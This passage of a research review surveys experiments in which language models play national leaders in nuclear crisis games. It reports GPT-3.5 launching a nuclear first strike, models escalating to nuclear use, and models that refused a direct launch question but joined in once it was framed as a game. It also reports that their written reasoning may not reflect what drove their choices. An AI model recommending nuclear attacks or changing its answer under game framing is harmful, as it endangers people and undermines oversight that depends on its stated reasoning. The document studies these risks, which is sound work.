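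Earlier experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival that had just acquired nuclear weapons, to neutralise the threat. That study also used a language model to describe the consequences of each action. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, considers this kind of arrangement dangerous because a model's wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens. Payne avoided the problem by using fixed rules.

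### Stakes and stated reasons

A language model playing a president loses nothing if the president's country is destroyed. This is true even when the model is told that its actions will have real-world consequences, as Stanford HAI reports the agents in the 2024 experiment were. It matters most for the player that a threat is meant to deter. If that player treats annihilation as just another way to lose a game, the threat will have little effect, which may partly explain the low success rate of threats in Payne's tournament.

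Models also respond differently when a decision is framed as a game. In the Japanese-language study, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Their choices in the game may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do if they treated the missiles as real.

The models' written reasoning about credibility resembled that of Cold War strategists. Payne found explicit reasoning about commitment in 85% of Claude's games, 71% of Gemini's and 62% of GPT-5.2's. Gemini presented its erratic behaviour as a strategy, writing, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." The idea resembles Schelling's, but Payne's briefing had already described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of risk, so Gemini did not need to come up with it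 on its own.

It is harder to establish whether such reasoning produced the choices. Payne had each model write its assessment before choosing and fed that text into the decision, so the models could not have invented the assessment afterwards as an excuse. Claude also described a limit, which was to threaten enemy cities without attacking them, and kept to it in all 14 of its games. But GPT-5.2 often accurately described how its restraint was failing and then stayed restrained anyway. Shi and colleagues warn that a model's private plan is also generated text and may not reflect the process behind its action. A stronger test would be to alter the written reasoning and see whether the choice changed.

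### The decision that is still missing

None of these experiments shows what a model does in the defender's position in the attack game, when its country is devastated and firing back would achieve nothing. In the Japanese-language study, the victim has no nuclear weapons. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lets two agents attack or wait, but play stops after the first attack. Jensen and colleagues asked how far a state should escalate in a crisis or conflict, but gave no separate results for retaliation after a devastating strike.

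In Payne's games, the opponent had a chance to respond after 28 uses of nuclear weapons, and it de-escalated only four times. These are the nearest cases to pointless retaliation, but the opponent still had forces and territory and could regain ground by hitting back harder, so even an agent that judged each act purely by its future consequences might have retaliated. After the all-out attacks on Gemini, the game ended before it could reply.

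Researchers could test without much difficulty whether having made a threat affects whether a model carries it out. They could tell a model that its country has been destroyed, that its submarines have survived and that firing would save nobody. In half of the runs, the model would already have threatened to retaliate. If it fired more often in those runs, that would be evidence that the threat had an effect. A second model could play the attacker, with access to the first model's responses from earlier runs. Both models' training data would probably include the literature on deterrence, so the defender might just repeat a familiar argument. An attacker would still have to take that response into account, because the missiles would do the same damage whatever led the defender to fire.

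The inconsistency of current models could itself help deter an attack. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and that on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If answers varied as much after a first strike, an attacker could hardly be 99% sure that the model would not retaliate, even if it usually didn't. This would be a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, with the software as the source of the chance. The same inconsistency might also lead the model to fire after a false alarm.
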